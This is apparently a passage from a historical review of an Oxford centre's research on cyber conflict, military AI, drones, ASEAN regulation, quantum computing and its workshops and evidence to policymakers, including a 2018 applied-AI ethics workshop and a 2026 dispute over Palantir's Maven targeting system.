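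An obvious objection is that enemies would paint red crosses on their tanks. The authors replied that this already breaches the laws of war and that the Red Cross could help identify false sites. They also specified that the weapon should react only to symbols that its human planners had not expected. This means the weapon will not spare a hospital if the planners know about its red cross but wrongly decide that it is a trick.

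A subtler trick is to alter an image so that a machine misreads it. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and an image classifier labelled every one as a speed-limit sign. Galliott and Scholz cited a second team that found no errors when it used a detector, a program that must first locate the sign in a whole scene. The first team had skipped that step by cropping its pictures by hand. Galliott and Scholz still wanted more research, and suggested publishing the code and images so that others could try to break them.

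The later paper *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tested only the easy part of the proposal, using a standard detector to pick out the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Recognising a wounded soldier who can no longer fight is much harder, and many buildings that armies must not attack have no marking. For schools and places of worship, the proposal relies on programming their locations into the weapon, so their protection depends on how accurate and complete the map is.

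Galliott and Scholz presented their idea as an answer to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which they read as seeking a ban on all AI in weapons. But the campaign mainly feared machines deciding who lives and dies. In Galliott and Scholz's design, humans choose the target and the machine can only spare it, so a government could adopt the safeguard and also ban autonomous weapons. The proposal is sensible, but it does little to rebut the case for a ban.

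### South-East Asia and the timing of rules

Galliott's other article in the archive, *Closing the capability gap* (Austin Wyatt and Jai Galliott, 2020), is about the spread and regulation of military drones in South-East Asia. They argued that the region had reached a turning point at which ASEAN, the association of its states, could still shape how its members developed and acquired unmanned aircraft and vessels. They argued that a regional framework would lower the risk of clashes and that members could then use the same drones against shared security threats. The article switches between the terms "autonomous" and "unmanned", but a drone with a remote pilot is not an autonomous weapon, and rules for one may not fit the other.

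ASEAN has since issued statements but set no limits. In 2025 its defence ministers adopted a statement on AI and its foreign ministers expressed concern about autonomous weapons, according to the Lowy Institute. The institute, an Australian think tank, was still urging the region to agree on rules. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* reports that the Philippines and Indonesia have signalled interest in buying autonomous weapons, and that Singapore used a 2024 exercise to demonstrate an AI system that supports military decisions. Wyatt and Galliott were right that military interest would outpace regulation, but they expected ASEAN to do more than it has.

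Neil Renic's 2020 seminar was also about when to regulate. Governments that write rules early have to guess what the technology will do, but if they wait, armed forces will have bought the weapons and will resist giving them up. South-East Asia now faces the problem of regulating late. RSIS's *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the Killer Robots Debate* (2025) points out that the definition of an autonomous weapon could determine whether new rules cover systems that states already own. Only four South-East Asian states take part in the United Nations expert group on these weapons.

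### Chinese plans for AI in war

In November 2017 Elsa Kania, a guest speaker at the Centre, explained that the Chinese armed forces expected AI to change the character of warfare. They spoke of moving from "informatized" war, which depends on networks and data, to "intelligentized" war, in which AI would be critical to military power. The United States had led in the earlier technologies, but Kania thought the lead in AI could remain contested. The abstract of her talk, *Singularity on the Battlefield?* (University of Oxford, 2017), also mentions the danger that an arms race would make crises harder to manage.

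In a chapter of the white paper to which Weber contributed, Kania wrote that Chinese military writers admitted their commanders had weaknesses and hoped AI could help make up for them. The writers studied Deep Green, an American military research programme to support commanders, and drew inspiration from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Go is a doubtful guide to war, since both players see the whole board and neither can change the rules. The writers also seemed to expect combat to become too fast for human thought. Kania inferred that China might take humans out of some decisions for practical reasons, while combining human and machine judgement in others.

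### Satellites, digital money and quantum computers

The Centre did less research outside cyber conflict and AI, and on more varied topics. Nikita Chiu, an Oxford researcher, studied spacecraft that repair or refuel satellites in orbit, and argued for international cooperation to govern them. A spacecraft that can take hold of a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The two approaches look alike from the ground, so one country could mistake another's repair mission for an attack without agreed rules on who may approach which satellites and how much notice they must give.

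Geoff Goodell of University College London worked on private digital payments. In *Can Cryptocurrencies Preserve Privacy and Comply with Regulations?*, which the department's archive lists under November 2018, he and Tomaso Aste sought an alternative to both bank payments that leave a complete record and cryptocurrencies that regulators cannot follow. They looked for designs that would let regulators audit the system while users stayed anonymous. In their work on digital identity, they also argued that people should be able to keep several identities that nobody can link together. This is hard to reconcile with the Estonian system that the older Cyber Studies Programme had studied, in which each resident has a single personal code.

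In September 2018 Kello hosted a talk entitled "Why Quantum Computing Will Not Destabilize International Security". Jon Lindsay, his opponent in the 2014 debate on cyber conflict, made that case in a paper of the same name. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic, and a state that suddenly read its rivals' secrets might be tempted to act on them. But the rivals can anticipate this and switch to encryption that resists quantum computers. A successful codebreaker would also still have to collect the right messages, understand them and persuade a government to use them. Lindsay similarly thought that organisation and politics limited what cyberweapons could achieve. His argument about quantum computing is weaker for old secrets, because a state can store encrypted messages now and read them once it has a quantum computer that can break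 the encryption.

### Subjects outside the AI agenda

None of the 48 titles in the archive mentions the danger of humans losing control of AI systems, or alignment, the problem of making those systems pursue the goals people intend. Galliott and Scholz came closest, but they treated superintelligence as a speculative distraction from improving existing weapons. The white paper with Weber's chapter mentioned that an AI could escape human control, but focused on competition between political systems.

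Another Oxford institution, the Future of Humanity Institute, studied risks to humanity's long-term survival and already had a programme on AI governance in the same years. One of its leading figures was Allan Dafoe, whom Oxford Talks' *When Speed Kills* describes as a senior research fellow in the international politics of AI. According to American University, the institute also helped sponsor *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 99-page report on digital, physical and political threats.

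The Centre's interests overlapped with the institute's. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at the institute, wrote the white paper's chapter on China's AI strategy, which covered the government's plans for its AI industry and the obstacles to them. Weber's chapter covered the spread of the equipment abroad. With the institute nearby, the Centre had less reason to take up alignment, and its staff mostly studied states and security. Leaving alignment out still narrowed its view of AI. Its publications treat AI almost entirely as a tool that governments, armies and companies use, for good or ill, and hardly ever as something that might not do what they want.

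## How the Centre tried to influence policy

The Centre wanted the governments and companies it studied to use its research. It described itself as "a bridge between researchers and the worlds of technology and policymaking". The mission statement at the back of its *Workshop on Applied Artificial Intelligence* set three aims: to produce new knowledge on practical problems, to influence major policy decisions and opinions, and to guide the work of leading technology developers and policymakers.

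The last two aims are hard to achieve, and it is even harder to show that they have been achieved. A research centre influences a decision only if someone in office acts differently because of its work, and officials seldom record where they got an idea. The Centre's activities are well documented, but there is much less evidence that they influenced policy. The clearest example is a remark by Kello that a House of Lords committee took up.

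### The applied AI workshop

On 16 March 2018 the Centre held a workshop at Lady Margaret Hall, an Oxford college, on the ethics and practical use of AI in organisations. It organised the workshop with two American companies: Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, government agencies and businesses, and r4 Technologies, which sells AI software meant to make organisations run better. r4 and Kluz Ventures, the Centre's core funder, paid for the event.

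John Grant, Palantir's director of privacy and civil liberties engineering, and his team presented on privacy, according to the Centre. Two r4 executives, Ralf-Dieter Wagner and David Bradley, spoke about lessons from companies that had adopted AI early. The delegates included staff of the European Commission, the European Parliament, three banks, News Corp UK and the chemicals company Croda. Firlej also lists IBM. The Centre named no consumer or civil liberties group among them, although much of the discussion concerned people subject to automated decisions.

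The workshop's report recommended an ethical code of conduct for companies and an accountability framework covering an algorithm's developers, the companies behind it and the people who rely on it to make decisions. Participants wanted a human to review any decision that might harm a person's rights, and someone to check that the reviewer had not "rubber stamped" the machine's output. Reviewers' corrections would also help developers improve the algorithm.

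The participants thought that designers should collect only the personal information a system needs, and that anyone significantly affected by a decision should be able to get an explanation that a human can understand. They recognised that explaining decisions is difficult when an algorithm keeps changing in response to new data. They also saw that bias can build up over several steps, for example if a bank feeds its lending model a score that another firm's algorithm calculated from skewed data.

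Most of this was sensible, but little of it was new. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, already included rules that limited the personal data organisations could collect and restricted important decisions made entirely by machine. It took effect ten weeks after the workshop. The workshop's most useful advice was that, for human review to work, the people in charge of an automated system should know how it fails and how someone could subvert it.

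The report is inconsistent about the value of an ethical code. Its opening summary calls a code "essential", because without an enforceable one, unscrupulous organisations will seek out equally unscrupulous technology suppliers. Participants compared programmers with lawyers, who can lose the right to practise for breaking their profession's rules. But the passage on education says a specific code "would almost certainly be outdated the moment it was completed", and the conclusion says the search for a lasting one may be a "Sisyphean ordeal". The report recommends that organisations instead develop better ways of discussing ethics, with help from "institutions such as this Centre".

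A discussion cannot stop a race to the bottom, because the companies causing it can ignore the discussion. The fear of obsolescence also seems exaggerated, since collecting little data, explaining decisions and reviewing them properly are still reasonable duties in 2026, after eight years of rapid change in AI. A short code could have set out those duties and left the technical detail to guidance that is easier to revise. The report's preferred alternative also created work for the Centre.

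### The sponsor's part in the findings

The first of the report's three main conclusions is that "Organizational Yield is emerging as a new management discipline". The phrase means using AI to connect data from a company's separate departments and find opportunities that none of them would see alone. The sponsor, r4, was already using the phrase before the workshop. Oxford Talks lists a seminar by Wagner, organised by Kello, entitled "Applied AI for Organizational Yield" on 7 February 2018, five weeks before the workshop.

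About a third of the report's discussion presents r4's case. It describes AI for businesses as being on the verge of rapid adoption and credits r4 with a set of design principles. One of them, "Data as Fuel", recommends a "proprietary 'market ontology'", roughly a company's own map of how its data relate to its market. Another is that executives should treat AI as a matter for the board and not leave it to the IT department. That is plausible advice, but it also suits a company that sells AI to executives. The only reference in this part is to a 2017 document by the software firm Rage Frameworks and the consultancy Gartner. The report cites no independent study showing that the approach improves results.

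The commercial and ethical halves of the report are also in tension. r4 wanted companies to join up their data and "continuously sense what people want" in ever smaller market segments, while the ethics section recommends that designers gather as little personal data as possible. r4 also praised software that shortens the time between analysis and result by recommending actions automatically, but a reviewer under pressure to act quickly is more likely to approve whatever the software recommends. r4 did say that human judgement should guide AI, but nobody explained how much of the promised speed a company would have to give up as a result.

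The sponsors did not control everything in the report. Its advice to collect less data goes against the interests of companies whose business is analysing data, and it calls the future value of hoarded data "highly speculative". Palantir may deserve some credit for this, since its privacy team led that part of the day. But the report also presents Palantir's way of combining its managers' and employees' values as an example for the industry, without outside evidence that it worked. Steven Wendler, an r4 employee, returned in May 2019 for a seminar on how to adopt AI. The Centre's website lists that seminar but no follow-up to the ethical recommendations.

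### The rubber stamp in war

The warning about rubber-stamped decisions has since become relevant to Palantir. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Palantir's AI-enabled military system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

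Palantir could be right about the software, and the human review could still have failed. If the intelligence was out of date, the program may have worked as designed on bad information, an error that human reviewers are supposed to catch. More than 1,000 targets in a day is over 40 an hour. This pace does not prove that anyone approved targets without checking them properly, since many teams can work at once, but it leaves less time to question an old record.

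The 2018 workshop dealt with business and public services, and its report does not discuss choosing military targets. Its advice still applies, because an officer who approves a strike needs to know how the system can fail and have enough time to disagree with it. Palantir had co-organised the workshop eight years before the dispute. The dispute makes the workshop's warning look perceptive, but is not evidence that the workshop changed how Palantir or any army worked.

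### Kello's evidence to the House of Lords

Kello reached policymakers more directly on 24 January 2018, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords International Relations Committee at the first session of its inquiry into British foreign policy. The other witnesses were Neville Bolt of King's College London, Michael Clarke of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, and Paul Maidment of the consultancy Oxford Analytica. The transcript, *UK Foreign Policy in Changed World Conditions* (2018), shows that the chairman, Lord Howell, began with Kello's new book and asked him to explain "unpeace". Clarke then used the word in his own answers.

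Kello told the peers that Russia understood it could do serious harm through computers, and that Western governments would respond mildly as long as the harm did not look like an act of war. He ranked the United States and Britain above Russia in their ability to attack through cyberspace, though he admitted that researchers without security clearance could not see much of that ability. He thought Russia's advantage was in doctrine, the principles for using cyber weapons.

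Some of the peers were unconvinced. Lord Grocott pointed out that NATO and the European Union had expanded far into eastern Europe, so it was hard to see how Russia was succeeding. Kello accepted this but replied that open societies are more exposed to foreign propaganda than Russia and China are. Lord Hannay asked whether cyberspace differed from the many technologies that democracies had adapted to during the Cold War. Kello compared it with the bomber, which politicians in the 1930s thought unstoppable until radar helped Britain defend itself. He feared that technology might now move too fast for defenders ever to catch up.

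Maidment told the committee he believed Russia had hoped that interfering in the American election would help get sanctions lifted, but that the interference had damaged relations so badly that the plan backfired. Kello had shown that Russia could cause disruption with few resources, but not that this got Russia what it wanted.

Kello also told the committee that China spread its model of internet control when it sold telecommunications equipment to countries such as Zimbabwe. Weber's study for the Centre, published the following year, partly supported this claim but found that the demand came from the buyers. A committee that heard only Kello's account might therefore have overestimated how much China directed the process.

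Kello offered more diagnosis than advice. He said Britain should strengthen its ties with American institutions, which would outlast any president, and international organisations needed to adapt so that companies such as Facebook and Google could take part in talks about rules for cyberspace. He did not describe his more ambitious proposal, punctuated deterrence, which would punish hostile acts according to their accumulated effect, although it was in the book that Lord Howell had introduced.

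The committee used Kello's evidence. Its December 2018 report, *UK Foreign Policy in a Shifting World Order*, quoted his remark that an attacker can gravely harm a country "without firing a single gun", according to the Centre's *UK House of Lords Publishes Report Including Centre Director Lucas Kello's Testimony*. When the Lords debated the report in May 2019, Wired-Gov's *UK foreign policy report debated by Lords* listed new policies on cyber warfare and "new types of aggression" among its themes, explaining that technology can significantly harm a nation without traditional weapons. This explanation closely resembles what Kello had said 16 months earlier.

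Kello therefore influenced how a parliamentary committee described the problem, but it is much harder to show that he influenced what Britain did about it. Lords committees can advise the government but cannot make policy. UK Parliament's *UK foreign policy in a shifting world order report* (2019) records that the government responded on 6 March 2019. Less than two months after Kello spoke, Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Any tougher British policy towards Russia after that probably owed more to the attack than to his evidence.

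### The European Commission hearing

On 17 December 2018 Kello was one of five experts at a hearing in Brussels on "Strategic Autonomy in the Digital Age". Strategic autonomy is the European Union's term for the ability to act without depending on outsiders. The European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank, gave the experts a fixed set of questions and told them it would publish a full transcript. The other speakers included Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, and Bridget Kenyon of the security company Thales eSecurity.

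The hearing was partly about Europe's reliance on foreign components in important technologies. The Centre described this concern in its notice, *Centre Director Lucas Kello Discusses Cyber Threats at European Commission High-Level Hearing*, but did not report Kello's arguments or any use the Commission made of them.

Kello already had contacts in the Commission. Less than four weeks earlier, he had chaired a seminar in Oxford at which Paul Timmers, an Oxford researcher, debated European cybersecurity with James Morrison, who ran the office of the European commissioner Sir Julian King. *Will European Cybersecurity Policy Deliver Strategic Autonomy and Cyber Sovereignty?*, the Centre's announcement of the seminar, notes that the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had recently given a speech headlined "The Hour of European Sovereignty". So the Commission had chosen its direction before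 it heard from Kello. He may have affected the details, but later European efforts to reduce dependence on foreign technology are weak evidence that he did.

### Seminars and teaching

Officials also came to Oxford. In May 2018, Nick Dean of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, spoke on how the government's new "Fusion Doctrine" applied to cyberspace. The doctrine was meant to make departments use their economic, diplomatic and security powers together. A year later, the Foreign Office's cyber director, Alexander Evans, spoke on the international politics of cyberspace. Two former heads of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also gave talks. Sir John Adye covered the agency's hundred-year history, and Robert Hannigan covered technology conflict between East and West. Several guests came from companies, including Tantum Collins of DeepMind.

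These seminars probably did more to inform the Centre than to change policy. Dean was explaining a doctrine the government had already adopted, and Adye and Hannigan had left the agency they once ran. Researchers could learn how officials saw a problem, and students could meet people who had worked on it. An official might have taken an idea back to London, but a list of speakers is not evidence of that. The Department of Politics and International Relations reported Dean's and Collins's talks in its *Departmental news*, but these items publicised the Centre's connections more than any change in policy.

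The Centre also offered an executive education programme called "Cybersecurity: Frontiers of Strategy and Policy". Executive courses are for people in work, who may be able to apply what they learn sooner than undergraduates can. The Centre's website lists the course several times but doesn't report any results from it. Kello also gave a talk on his book at Microsoft in Brussels.

### Drones, space, development and Dubai

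Several smaller workshops also brought companies and policymakers together. The Centre called its drone industry workshop the first "Robotic Skies", which suggests that it planned more, but its website lists no second one. It later held "Future Skies", on how private industry and public policy were shaping the space sector. A policy report usually needs someone to take it to officials and keep pressing its recommendations, but the Centre was doing very little by the time the "Future Skies" report came out in April 2020.

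A workshop on technology for international development had a better chance of affecting policy, because Britain's Department for International Development held it jointly with the Centre. The department had its own aid budget and could have tried out a good idea without first persuading another department. But the government merged it into the Foreign Office in September 2020, so the Centre lost its original partner. The Centre announced the workshop on its website but lists no aid programme there that came out of it.

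Individual researchers also presented their work to international audiences. Nikita Chiu, who studied the governance of space, spoke at a high-level forum organised by the United Nations and Germany, and Tommaso De Zan spoke at the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. Speaking at these meetings does not mean that their research influenced policy decisions.

The Centre's most explicit partnership with a foreign government was its agreement with Smart Dubai, a government department whose mandate was to use technology to make Dubai the happiest city on earth. Smart Dubai signed the agreement in 2018 at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai. The two sides promised to exchange expertise on AI, blockchain, big data, drones and other technologies, according to the Centre. Zawya's press release *Smart Dubai and University of Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs* has almost the same wording,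 so the two accounts do not corroborate each other. Neither mentions a specific project or policy that the partners had agreed to work on.

An exchange of expertise could have been a good test of the principles from the AI workshop seven months earlier. A city that collects large amounts of data about its residents has to decide how little data it needs and how to explain its decisions to them. These protections matter more in Dubai than in a democracy, because its residents cannot vote out a government that misuses their data. The announcement included a promise of expertise on big data and drones, but no commitment to either protection.
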